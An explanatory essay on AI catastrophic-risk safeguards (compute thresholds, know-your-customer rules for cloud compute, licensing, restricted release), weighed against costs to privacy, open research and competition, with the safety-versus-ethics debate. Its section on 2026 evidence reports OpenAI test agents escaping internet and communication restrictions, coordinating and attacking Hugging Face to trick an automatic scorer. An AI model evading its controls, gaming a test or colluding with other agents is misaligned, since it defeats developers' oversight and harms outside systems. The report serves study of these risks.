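# Safeguards against catastrophic AI risk and their costs to privacy, open research and competition

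## The proposed safeguards and the people they would bind

Safeguards against catastrophic AI risk are rules and company practices meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing mass casualties, either through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of it. Some, such as testing a model before release, fall mainly on the developer. Others involve monitoring, identifying, licensing or excluding people, as when a cloud company reports its biggest customers or a start-up has to get permission before releasing a model. People who agree that AI could be dangerous still disagree, often sharply, about whether the protection justifies the harm to privacy, open research and competition.

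### How a model is made, and where someone could stop it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model to answer questions, write code or do other tasks. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone download, run and modify the model. These are known as open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model over the internet.

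Training and running an AI model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The two best known are 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, in a US executive order issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025. The US order also required reports on well-networked computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the European threshold in about 28 hours and the American one in just under twelve days.

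A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so this year's frontier models will soon be ordinary ones.

A model also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but those who want to govern AI often focus on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take away, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply, and the work they do is easy to measure. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it often needs thousands of chips in one data centre drawing a great deal of power. A small number of companies also dominate the main steps of making chips, including the lithography machines that print the circuits. Most developers rent their chips because, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer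 Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out, building and maintaining a data centre is impractical for them. Frontier work therefore depends on a handful of chip makers, cloud companies and laboratories, and a government that binds those firms indirectly binds everyone who relies on them.

The US government already uses this bottleneck. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. But in March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

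Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, though. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train. They also cite researchers who removed the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with $200 and a single chip. Rules on compute can therefore regulate the training of very large models, but they hardly affect small specialised models or what people do with a model they have already downloaded.

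### Four families of safeguard

Compute monitoring means collecting information on who uses large amounts of compute and for what. In the mildest version, developers track the compute used in their own training runs and tell the authorities when they cross a threshold. Stronger versions would have cloud companies report on their customers, or would put meters in the chips themselves. European Union law already uses the mildest version, and a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that cloud billing records could be used today, while chip-level meters still need years of research and development. It also found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent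 technical means of checking them.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require companies that rent out compute to establish who their clients are, as banks have long had to do. In the scheme that Egan and Heim propose, a provider would verify any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute, keep records, and report those who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The provider could calculate each customer's use from the chip-hours it already bills. The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule in January 2024, for foreign customers only. An entry in the AI policy archive AGORA, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists it as not enacted, but relies on a copy from March 2025. The department issued weaker guidance for chip sellers in May 2025. Under the guidance, as described in the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New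 Guidance*, companies should vet new customers and evaluate cloud providers for signs of illegal diversion.

Licensing goes further by forbidding anyone to build or release a model without an authority's permission. Its advocates disagree widely about the threshold at which it should apply. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for treaties and found thresholds for oversight ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Some of the proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a few add another above which nobody could. American law stops well short of licensing. The state laws surveyed in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from California, New York and Illinois, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In Congress, Hashim, Irwin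 and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which would require approval before release. None has become law, though they note that mandatory approval would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Restricted release, in which a developer gives a model only to selected users or withholds its weights from the public, requires no law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the weights of their strongest models. Governments can also influence this choice. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one developer in June 2026 released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and told the government who they were.

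| Safeguard | Who must act | Who loses what | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | Developers; in stronger versions also cloud companies and chip makers | Developers and cloud customers lose some secrecy about the scale and purpose of their work | EU law for developers above a threshold; chip-level metering only a proposal |
| KYC rules | Cloud companies and chip sellers | Customers lose anonymity, and those who fail the check lose service | US guidance for chip sellers; US cloud rule proposed, with no enactment on record |
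| Licensing | Developers apply, an authority decides | Developers lose the right to build or release at will; users may wait or go without | Bills in the US Congress, none enacted; some informal government review |
| Restricted release | Developers | Everyone outside the chosen group loses the model, or the chance to study and modify its weights | Common company practice, sometimes at a government's request |

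These measures depend on one another. A licensing requirement that starts at 10^25 FLOP does little if the authority cannot tell who has passed that threshold, and Egan and Heim say that a KYC scheme could lay the groundwork for later safety regulation. Anyone judging a modest duty to keep records therefore has to decide whether to judge it alone or together with what might follow it.

### Three kinds of cost

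The losses in the table are of different sorts, and arguments about AI safeguards often run them together.

Sastry and colleagues see real promise in governing compute, but they concede that reports on cloud customers could expose sensitive information about individuals and companies. To reduce this risk, they propose governing only industrial-scale computing and exempting consumer hardware.

People lose freedom to research and publish when they are barred from training a model, examining how one works, publishing their findings or releasing the weights. A scientist can lose this freedom without being identified.

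Competition is lost when companies can't enter the market or stay in it. Paperwork that a large company hardly notices may be too much for a small one. Large companies may also shape the rules to their own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. Sastry and colleagues describe sceptics' worry that even know-your-customer (KYC) checks with a high threshold, limited to very large users today, will cover a sizeable part of the industry as everyone's use of compute grows. Trade secrets are hard to classify as either a privacy or a competition concern. If a file describing a laboratory's training methods leaks from a regulator, the damage is mostly commercial because a rival can catch up, though the leak resembles a breach of privacy.

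Reducing a safeguard's harm to research can increase its harm to privacy. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so, as Mayer Brown recounts, it switched the models off for everybody. Researchers lost access overnight, but no user had to show identification. Had Anthropic already checked its users' nationality, most Americans could presumably have kept their access, but they would have given up some privacy. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

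### Two camps and the quarrel of 2023

Much of the public argument over these measures has been between two groups. The catastrophe-focused camp gives priority to preventing mass-casualty misuse of AI or loss of control over it, while the harm-focused camp gives priority to harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, exploitation and corporate power. The camps roughly correspond to the fields academics usually call AI safety and AI ethics.

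AI safety and AI ethics developed separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on the possibility that a machine with general intelligence could end human life. AI ethics came out of longer traditions of studying how automated systems affect society, and it gained momentum once deployed systems began causing harms that researchers could document.

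In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Its signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter cited, among other research, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply. The summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says that AI is already causing harm and attributes that harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability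 and exploitative labour practices. In a passage reproduced by Axbom (2023), they called the Future of Life Institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The disagreement was narrower than the tone implied. The four experts quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around them.

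Two months later, a one-sentence statement declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, but also Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the systems in question.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) identifies the complaints that the AI safety and AI ethics camps make about each other. Critics of AI safety say that attention to unlikely disasters draws money and talent away from harms that are already happening, mostly to marginalised people. Critics of AI ethics doubt that its recommendations are workable. The paper finds an underlying disagreement about what it means for AI to go right, which AI safety treats as a problem of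 control and AI ethics as a problem of justice.

Not everyone belongs to one of these camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 papers from the two fields and used a language model to score how each dealt with the other side. About 95 per cent did not engage with it substantially, and only 32 papers were openly confrontational. Silence in a paper is weak evidence of its author's opinions, but it does suggest that most researchers do their work without joining the dispute. The sample also excludes the officials who write the rules. The Commerce Department justified its June 2026 order to Anthropic on grounds of national security, which is neither camp's starting point.

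Many organisations also share concerns with both sides. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging the US Senate to set binding safety standards for advanced AI and require independent audits. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed it, as did Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Cause. The letter describes the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and also criticises companies for releasing products that endanger their users.

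## The case that catastrophic risk justifies the costs

Even the strictest advocates of safeguards against catastrophic AI risk admit that their proposals would do damage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to outlaw a whole class of AI research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they describe such bans as "controversial and normally a bad idea". But they think it would be worse to let companies race to build superintelligence, by which they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

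The reasoning, much of which milder members of the camp share, goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI capabilities could kill enormous numbers of people, or put AI permanently beyond human control.
2. Competition pushes each developer to spend less on safety than all of them would prefer.
3. Nobody can repair that kind of harm afterwards, so control has to come before release.
4. Compute and model weights are among the few things that governments can control.
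5. Some loss of privacy, openness and competition is therefore a price worth paying.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who believes that AI could kill millions, but that governments can't effectively control it through chips, has no reason to accept chip monitoring.

### How strong the evidence of danger is

Estimates of the danger vary enormously. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that loss of control is the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon, and that human extinction would probably follow. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. They argue that society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less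 likely, as in the nuclear industry. But the survey figures are informed guesses and could be too high or too low.

People who think catastrophic risk justifies the costs of safeguards gained firmer evidence in 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the company's Claude Mythos Preview settled the question of whether AI models matter to national security. In his view, it showed that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He thinks biological dangers may soon follow, and serious loss-of-control risks may come not long after. He reports only the cyber danger as already here. He has a commercial interest in how people see his products, although he also knows them better than most.

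A month later, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had tried to stop the agents from accessing the internet or communicating with one another. The agents got around both restrictions and, without any human telling them to, attacked Hugging Face to try to pass the test.

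METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The most common reason agents joined the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people, and OpenAI says that some refused to take part.

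OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes that nobody was harmed and that the economic damage was minimal. But he worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

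The incident is good evidence that agents can work together against their developer's intentions, but weaker evidence for monitoring or excluding outsiders. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections it uses on its public products, and it found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Greenblatt's investigation did not cover the safeguards. Know-your-customer checks and release licences would not have helped, because the agents were OpenAI's own and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Supporters of these measures can reply that OpenAI predicts other models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities. Someone who downloads an open-source model can leave the monitoring off.

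### Why a careful company might cut corners

Companies usually have good reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones and courts and regulators punish their makers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that these reasons are weaker for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Racing makes this worse, because if being first is an advantage, a company that cuts back on testing gets ahead and its rivals feel pressure to do the same.

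Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote this, call it a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Suppose two companies each choose between developing carefully and rushing. The payoffs here are only illustrative, and company A's comes first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
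| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains a point by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B rushes, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so even if neither is reckless or malicious, both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

In the general version of the model, each company estimates the probability, p, that its rival will be careful, and compares the expected payoffs. With the numbers above, being careful is never the better choice. If the payoff for rushing while the other company is careful were only 2, the expected payoff would be 3p for being careful and 2p + (1 − p) for rushing. Being careful would then be better whenever p was above one half, so trust between the companies would start to matter. A penalty of 2 points for rushing, applied to the original table, would make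 being careful the better choice whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues think something like this happened in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where liability and regulation make companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

They acknowledge the model's limits. Being first may not bring a large advantage, since latecomers can copy the leader's research. Real companies also choose how careful to be by degrees and deal with each other repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. A company with the payoffs in the table would have continued training, though a public scandal presumably changes those payoffs.

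Even if the model is right, it mainly supports rules for developers. It doesn't justify checking cloud customers' identities or withholding weights from universities. Askell and colleagues also expect the problem to be worse when the leading companies are close together, which is awkward for anyone who values competition.

### Why control would have to come first

Liability applies after the harm is done, and a company can pay only what it has. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may therefore take too little account of disasters that would cost more than they own. And no one can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them.

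Scher and colleagues would step in even earlier, before training. They argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run models as well as how companies train them, which takes more invasive measures. An early limit on a few developers might therefore spare many users from monitoring later. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of. They prefer to limit compute, which a regulator can measure before anyone knows what the model can do.

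Scher and colleagues argue that releasing models and strengthening society's defences, as people do with most dangerous technologies, may not be enough. They say some attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to stop, and suggest biological weapons as an example. Even where defences would eventually work, attackers may strike before those defences are in place.

That reply is more convincing for biology than for hacking, because engineers can patch software and replace stolen passwords, but nobody can revive the victims of an engineered disease. Amodei also wrote in his June essay that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks. However, the evidence from 2026 is strongest for cyber harm, which is easier to repair. The claim that harm would be irreparable rests mostly on dangers that have not yet materialised.

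### Whether chips give enough control

People who make this case rely heavily on the bottleneck in chip-making, but developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers.

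Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They would instead ban the research that makes training more efficient. This would protect the privacy of everyone who owns a computer by restricting the freedom of a much smaller group, estimated at thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

Such a ban would be hard to enforce. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of high-end AI chip. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so anyone serious about advancing the frontier would need more chips and would be easier to notice.

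Evaders could also divide a large training run among many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine splitting 100,000 chips among twenty data centres, each drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Even if this made the run 30 per cent more expensive, a government could afford it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates countermeasures by their effectiveness and their burden on everyone else. It rates whistleblower programmes and a chip registry with verified locations as effective against private groups, with little burden on others. Against states, it rates the registry's effectiveness as medium and the whistleblower programmes' as low. It rejects caps on internet bandwidth, whose burden it rates as extreme.

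Compute controls look fairly workable against companies and private groups but much less so against a determined government. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to act quickly, because chips will keep spreading and governments may start building secret facilities.

### How much the camp would give up

Some people who make this case have asked for very little. Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 because, Amodei says, nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and detailed rules might have missed them. He now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further, proposing a global "pause button" that combines compute caps, chip registries, know-your-customer checks and licensing. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for a prohibition now, without waiting for another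 warning shot.

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster larger than sixteen H100 chips or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist yet.

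Countries that distrust each other would want proof of compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the temptation to cheat much as the payoff table does: a country will break an agreement if it values a better chance of winning more than it fears the extra risk of catastrophe. Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban. Some, such as whistleblower channels, intrude very little, but others include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, review of papers before publication, sting operations and polygraphs. He warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use these methods for political repression and to suppress legitimate research.

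Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring could infringe privacy rights, for instance if it extended to consumer hardware, and say that the choice of what to monitor should consider both the risks and the costs. They judge that the risks are "likely an overwhelming consideration in most cases". They don't argue for this judgment, and a reader who thinks catastrophe much less likely could reject it while accepting everything else they say.

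Technology might make safeguards less intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for ways to check compliance without exposing trade secrets, state secrets or personal data. But according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), monitoring built into chips remains unproven at scale and could threaten users' interests if governments introduced it haphazardly.

Scher and colleagues admit that a treaty could also help an authoritarian government. But they consider the present course far more dangerous, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up controlling it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) states that it is unclear how much chip monitoring would add to existing digital surveillance.

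Six months earlier, Barnett and Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, had made a comparison less favourable to a halt. They rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium under both a global halt and light regulation like today's, and as high only under a race led by the US government. They doubt that light regulation can last once AI becomes central to military and economic power, so the realistic alternative to a halt may be such a race. In that case, a halt looks safer for political freedom, but only to someone who already expects AI to become that powerful.

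## The case from present harms and corporate power

The harm-focused camp starts with people AI has already hurt. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) add migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies took for profit, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of generative models. They want these people to have a say in how AI develops, and they don't trust technology executives, or academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley, to decide for them.

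These harms have already happened, so nobody has to estimate their probability. People in this camp trace many of them to a few companies, and conclude that safeguards which rely on those companies would make the underlying problem worse. They also argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from duties the companies already have under privacy, labour and anti-discrimination law. Someone could agree that wrongful arrests deserve more attention than extinction and still not object to asking a cloud company to keep records of its biggest customers.

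### How far a few companies are to blame

The link between harm and corporate power is clearest in the labour behind AI. Kauffman and Hanna write in *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter* that data workers, who help train and moderate models, live with low wages, no benefits, constant surveillance and wage theft. In the letter they welcomed, members of Congress demanded answers from companies including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The link is less obvious for wrongful arrests, because a police force chose to rely on the software, and weakening a large technology company wouldn't necessarily change that choice.

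The AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, blames the concentration of power on how companies have chosen to build AI. Its *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues that the belief that more data and compute produce better models entrenched the companies that already controlled data, compute and the routes to customers.

Companies that rich can also influence the rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways they do it, in five categories. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and the team combined their notes with research on capture, including by tobacco, oil and drug companies.

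| Category | Some of the mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings with regulators, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | Officials moving between government and industry, or owning stakes in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | Setting standards through a consortium or a monopoly |
| Elusion of law | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing law, retaliating against whistleblowers |
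| Epistemic and discourse influence | Funding research, hyping technology, posing as a guardian of ethics |

The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from its own collection and 75 from Reuters, published around the time of three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025. It found 249 instances across 89 of the articles.

These figures are weak evidence of how common capture is. The researchers had deliberately collected articles about regulation and capture for the first group, and lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their choices they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and entirely different ones for 35. They then settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. Some of the mechanisms are also very broad. A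 company that publicly complains of unfair rules counts as "playing victim", whether or not any rule changes. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether these tactics affected regulation, so the study is much more useful as a list of tactics to watch for than as a measure of how often they work.

### Why the camp distrusts safeguards run by the industry

Know-your-customer rules and restricted release would both have large companies vet people who may be building rivals to their products. Licensing at least gives the decision to an authority, though people disagree about whether licences protect incumbents in practice.

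The political scientist Dave Karpf made a version of this complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), a reply to Amodei's essay on slowing AI development. Amodei had proposed putting independent evaluators inside every frontier company, creating common regulations for laboratories in democratic countries, and coordinating with China. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and that all three could be good ideas. But he thinks they all benefit Anthropic, which he regards as the leader in the race and which was preparing to go public.

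Karpf's most detailed objection is to the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned similar sums would be paid by funders invested in the company's success, while those who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

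Government inspectors would have the same pay problem, since their salaries are also far below Anthropic's, but a government can inspect and punish a company without its consent. Karpf acknowledges that Amodei wants testing to be compulsory, so his accusation that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is imprecise. He mainly objects that the compulsory tests would be the ones Anthropic already runs. METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example, has documented incidents at all the major AI companies. But Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. That would be a weakness even if METR's staff were completely honest.

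The consumer group Public Citizen raised a similar objection to the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that a House Republican and a House Democrat put forward in June 2026. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety reports and undergo audits by organisations licensed by a federal centre. Violations would cost $1 million each. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce them, the rules were "just words on paper". NetChoice, an industry group, criticised the same audits as a threat to trade secrets and private records. Branch and Karpf both want a stronger state, unlike people who oppose AI safeguards because they fear government power.

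### Why open weights are not the remedy

Many critics of corporate power don't see open-weight models as a solution to it. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2023) argue in *Open (for Business)* that "open" AI leaves the largest companies' power mostly intact.

Companies apply the label "open" to AI models that differ widely in how much they let outsiders inspect, reuse or build on them. Meta called its Llama 2 model open source even though the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, said it wasn't.

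Their main argument applies even to the most open projects. Suppose a university group wants to build a large model from scratch and publish everything about it. It needs carefully assembled data and a great deal of compute, which it will usually have to lease from a large technology company. If the model succeeds, serving it to millions of people takes still more compute. A group that starts from someone else's published weights avoids the cost of training, but the developer has already made the important decisions about how the model works, and the group must still pay to serve users. Traditional open-source software is different, because a programmer with an ordinary computer can often write, check and run it.

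Widder and colleagues add that openness can benefit the company that publishes a model, because outside developers improve it for free and the company sets the standards that others build to. They became suspicious because many of the loudest advocates for exempting open-source AI from regulation were the large technology companies that open models were supposed to challenge.

AI Now concedes that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched leading American models without anything like the scale US firms rely on. It replies that the large US firms are also adopting smaller models, and that cheaper AI increases demand, which they are best placed to serve. That may be right about selling AI, but it is less convincing about building it, since a company outside the dominant American group had just built a competitive model.

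Widder and colleagues take no position on whether openness is good in general, and they accept that it allows some useful auditing. Their argument suggests that restricting open weights would reduce competition less than opponents of such restrictions claim, but it isn't an argument for a restriction. A scientist who wants the weights for research could agree with all of it.

### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

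Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the 2023 pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", as quoted in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. The institute later argued that warnings of extinction and promises of utopia both make AI look all-powerful. In its view, the warnings help companies attract users and reduce policy to a choice between going faster and going slower. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the existential-risk thesis primarily an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power.

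The Future of Life Institute denied that it was ignoring present harms. Its FAQ on the letter, quoted by Fox Business, lists discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the harms it recognises. An organisation can recognise a harm without acting on it, though, and the present-harms camp's claim is about where attention and legislation go.

Much of the evidence for that claim is anecdotal. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* recounts a talk by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci at which an audience member objected that immediate risks such as chatbot addiction were already well known. She replied that she didn't see those discussions, only people debating mass unemployment and human extinction. Proving the claim would require showing that present harms received less attention or weaker laws because of the talk about catastrophe.

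The study by Birhane and colleagues provides little support for the claim. They found arguments justifying capture in 49 of their 100 articles and sorted them into 11 types. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. None of the 11 was about catastrophe, although the sample covered the 2023 summit in Britain, which focused on the dangers of frontier models. The study wasn't designed to test for diversion, but it suggests that companies resisting regulation mostly use more familiar arguments.

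The House draft is a better example. Along with its rules on catastrophic risk, it would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. According to the office of one of its sponsors, this would override a California law that makes AI companies disclose summaries of their training data, a kind of disclosure Gebru and colleagues had asked for in 2023. The ACLU warned that the ban could also block state rules on privacy and discrimination, and a civil rights coalition quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) objected that the draft left civil rights out. A letter published in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), which AI Now signed, calls the ban the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping."

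So a bill meant to prevent catastrophe could weaken protection from present harms, though fear of catastrophe was not necessarily the cause. The industry had wanted to override state laws for some time, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an attempt to do so. Some people who worry about catastrophe also rejected the bargain. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks overriding so many state laws would make it harmful on balance.

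### What the camp wants instead

Gebru and colleagues would make companies answer for what their products do and disclose their training data and model designs. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively. Birhane and colleagues want declarations of conflicts of interest, independent audits and support for labour organising.

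Others want to change the companies themselves through structural remedies, such as forcing one to sell its cloud business. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the public can't hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of its largest firms. AI Now also points to campaigns to limit particular uses of AI, including those by parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms and nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI.

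Most of these measures would bind companies and institutions that deploy AI, so they would have little effect on ordinary users' privacy. There is still some conflict with the catastrophe-focused camp, because publishing the design of a frontier model could help other people build one, which advocates of a research ban want to prevent.

### Who would suffer most in a catastrophe

Someone who fears catastrophe can argue that the camp's concern for the most vulnerable should make preventing catastrophe a high priority. An engineered pandemic would probably kill more people among those who can't afford to stay home from work or see a doctor. A cyberattack that shut down banks and hospitals would be hardest on people with no savings and nowhere else to go for treatment. Liability, one of the camp's preferred remedies, would come too late to protect them.

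People in the camp answer this differently. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues dismissed powerful digital minds as imaginary, and in 2025 AI Now cited a survey in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence. Neither point is very reassuring after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, because agents can carry out such an attack whether or not they count as generally intelligent.

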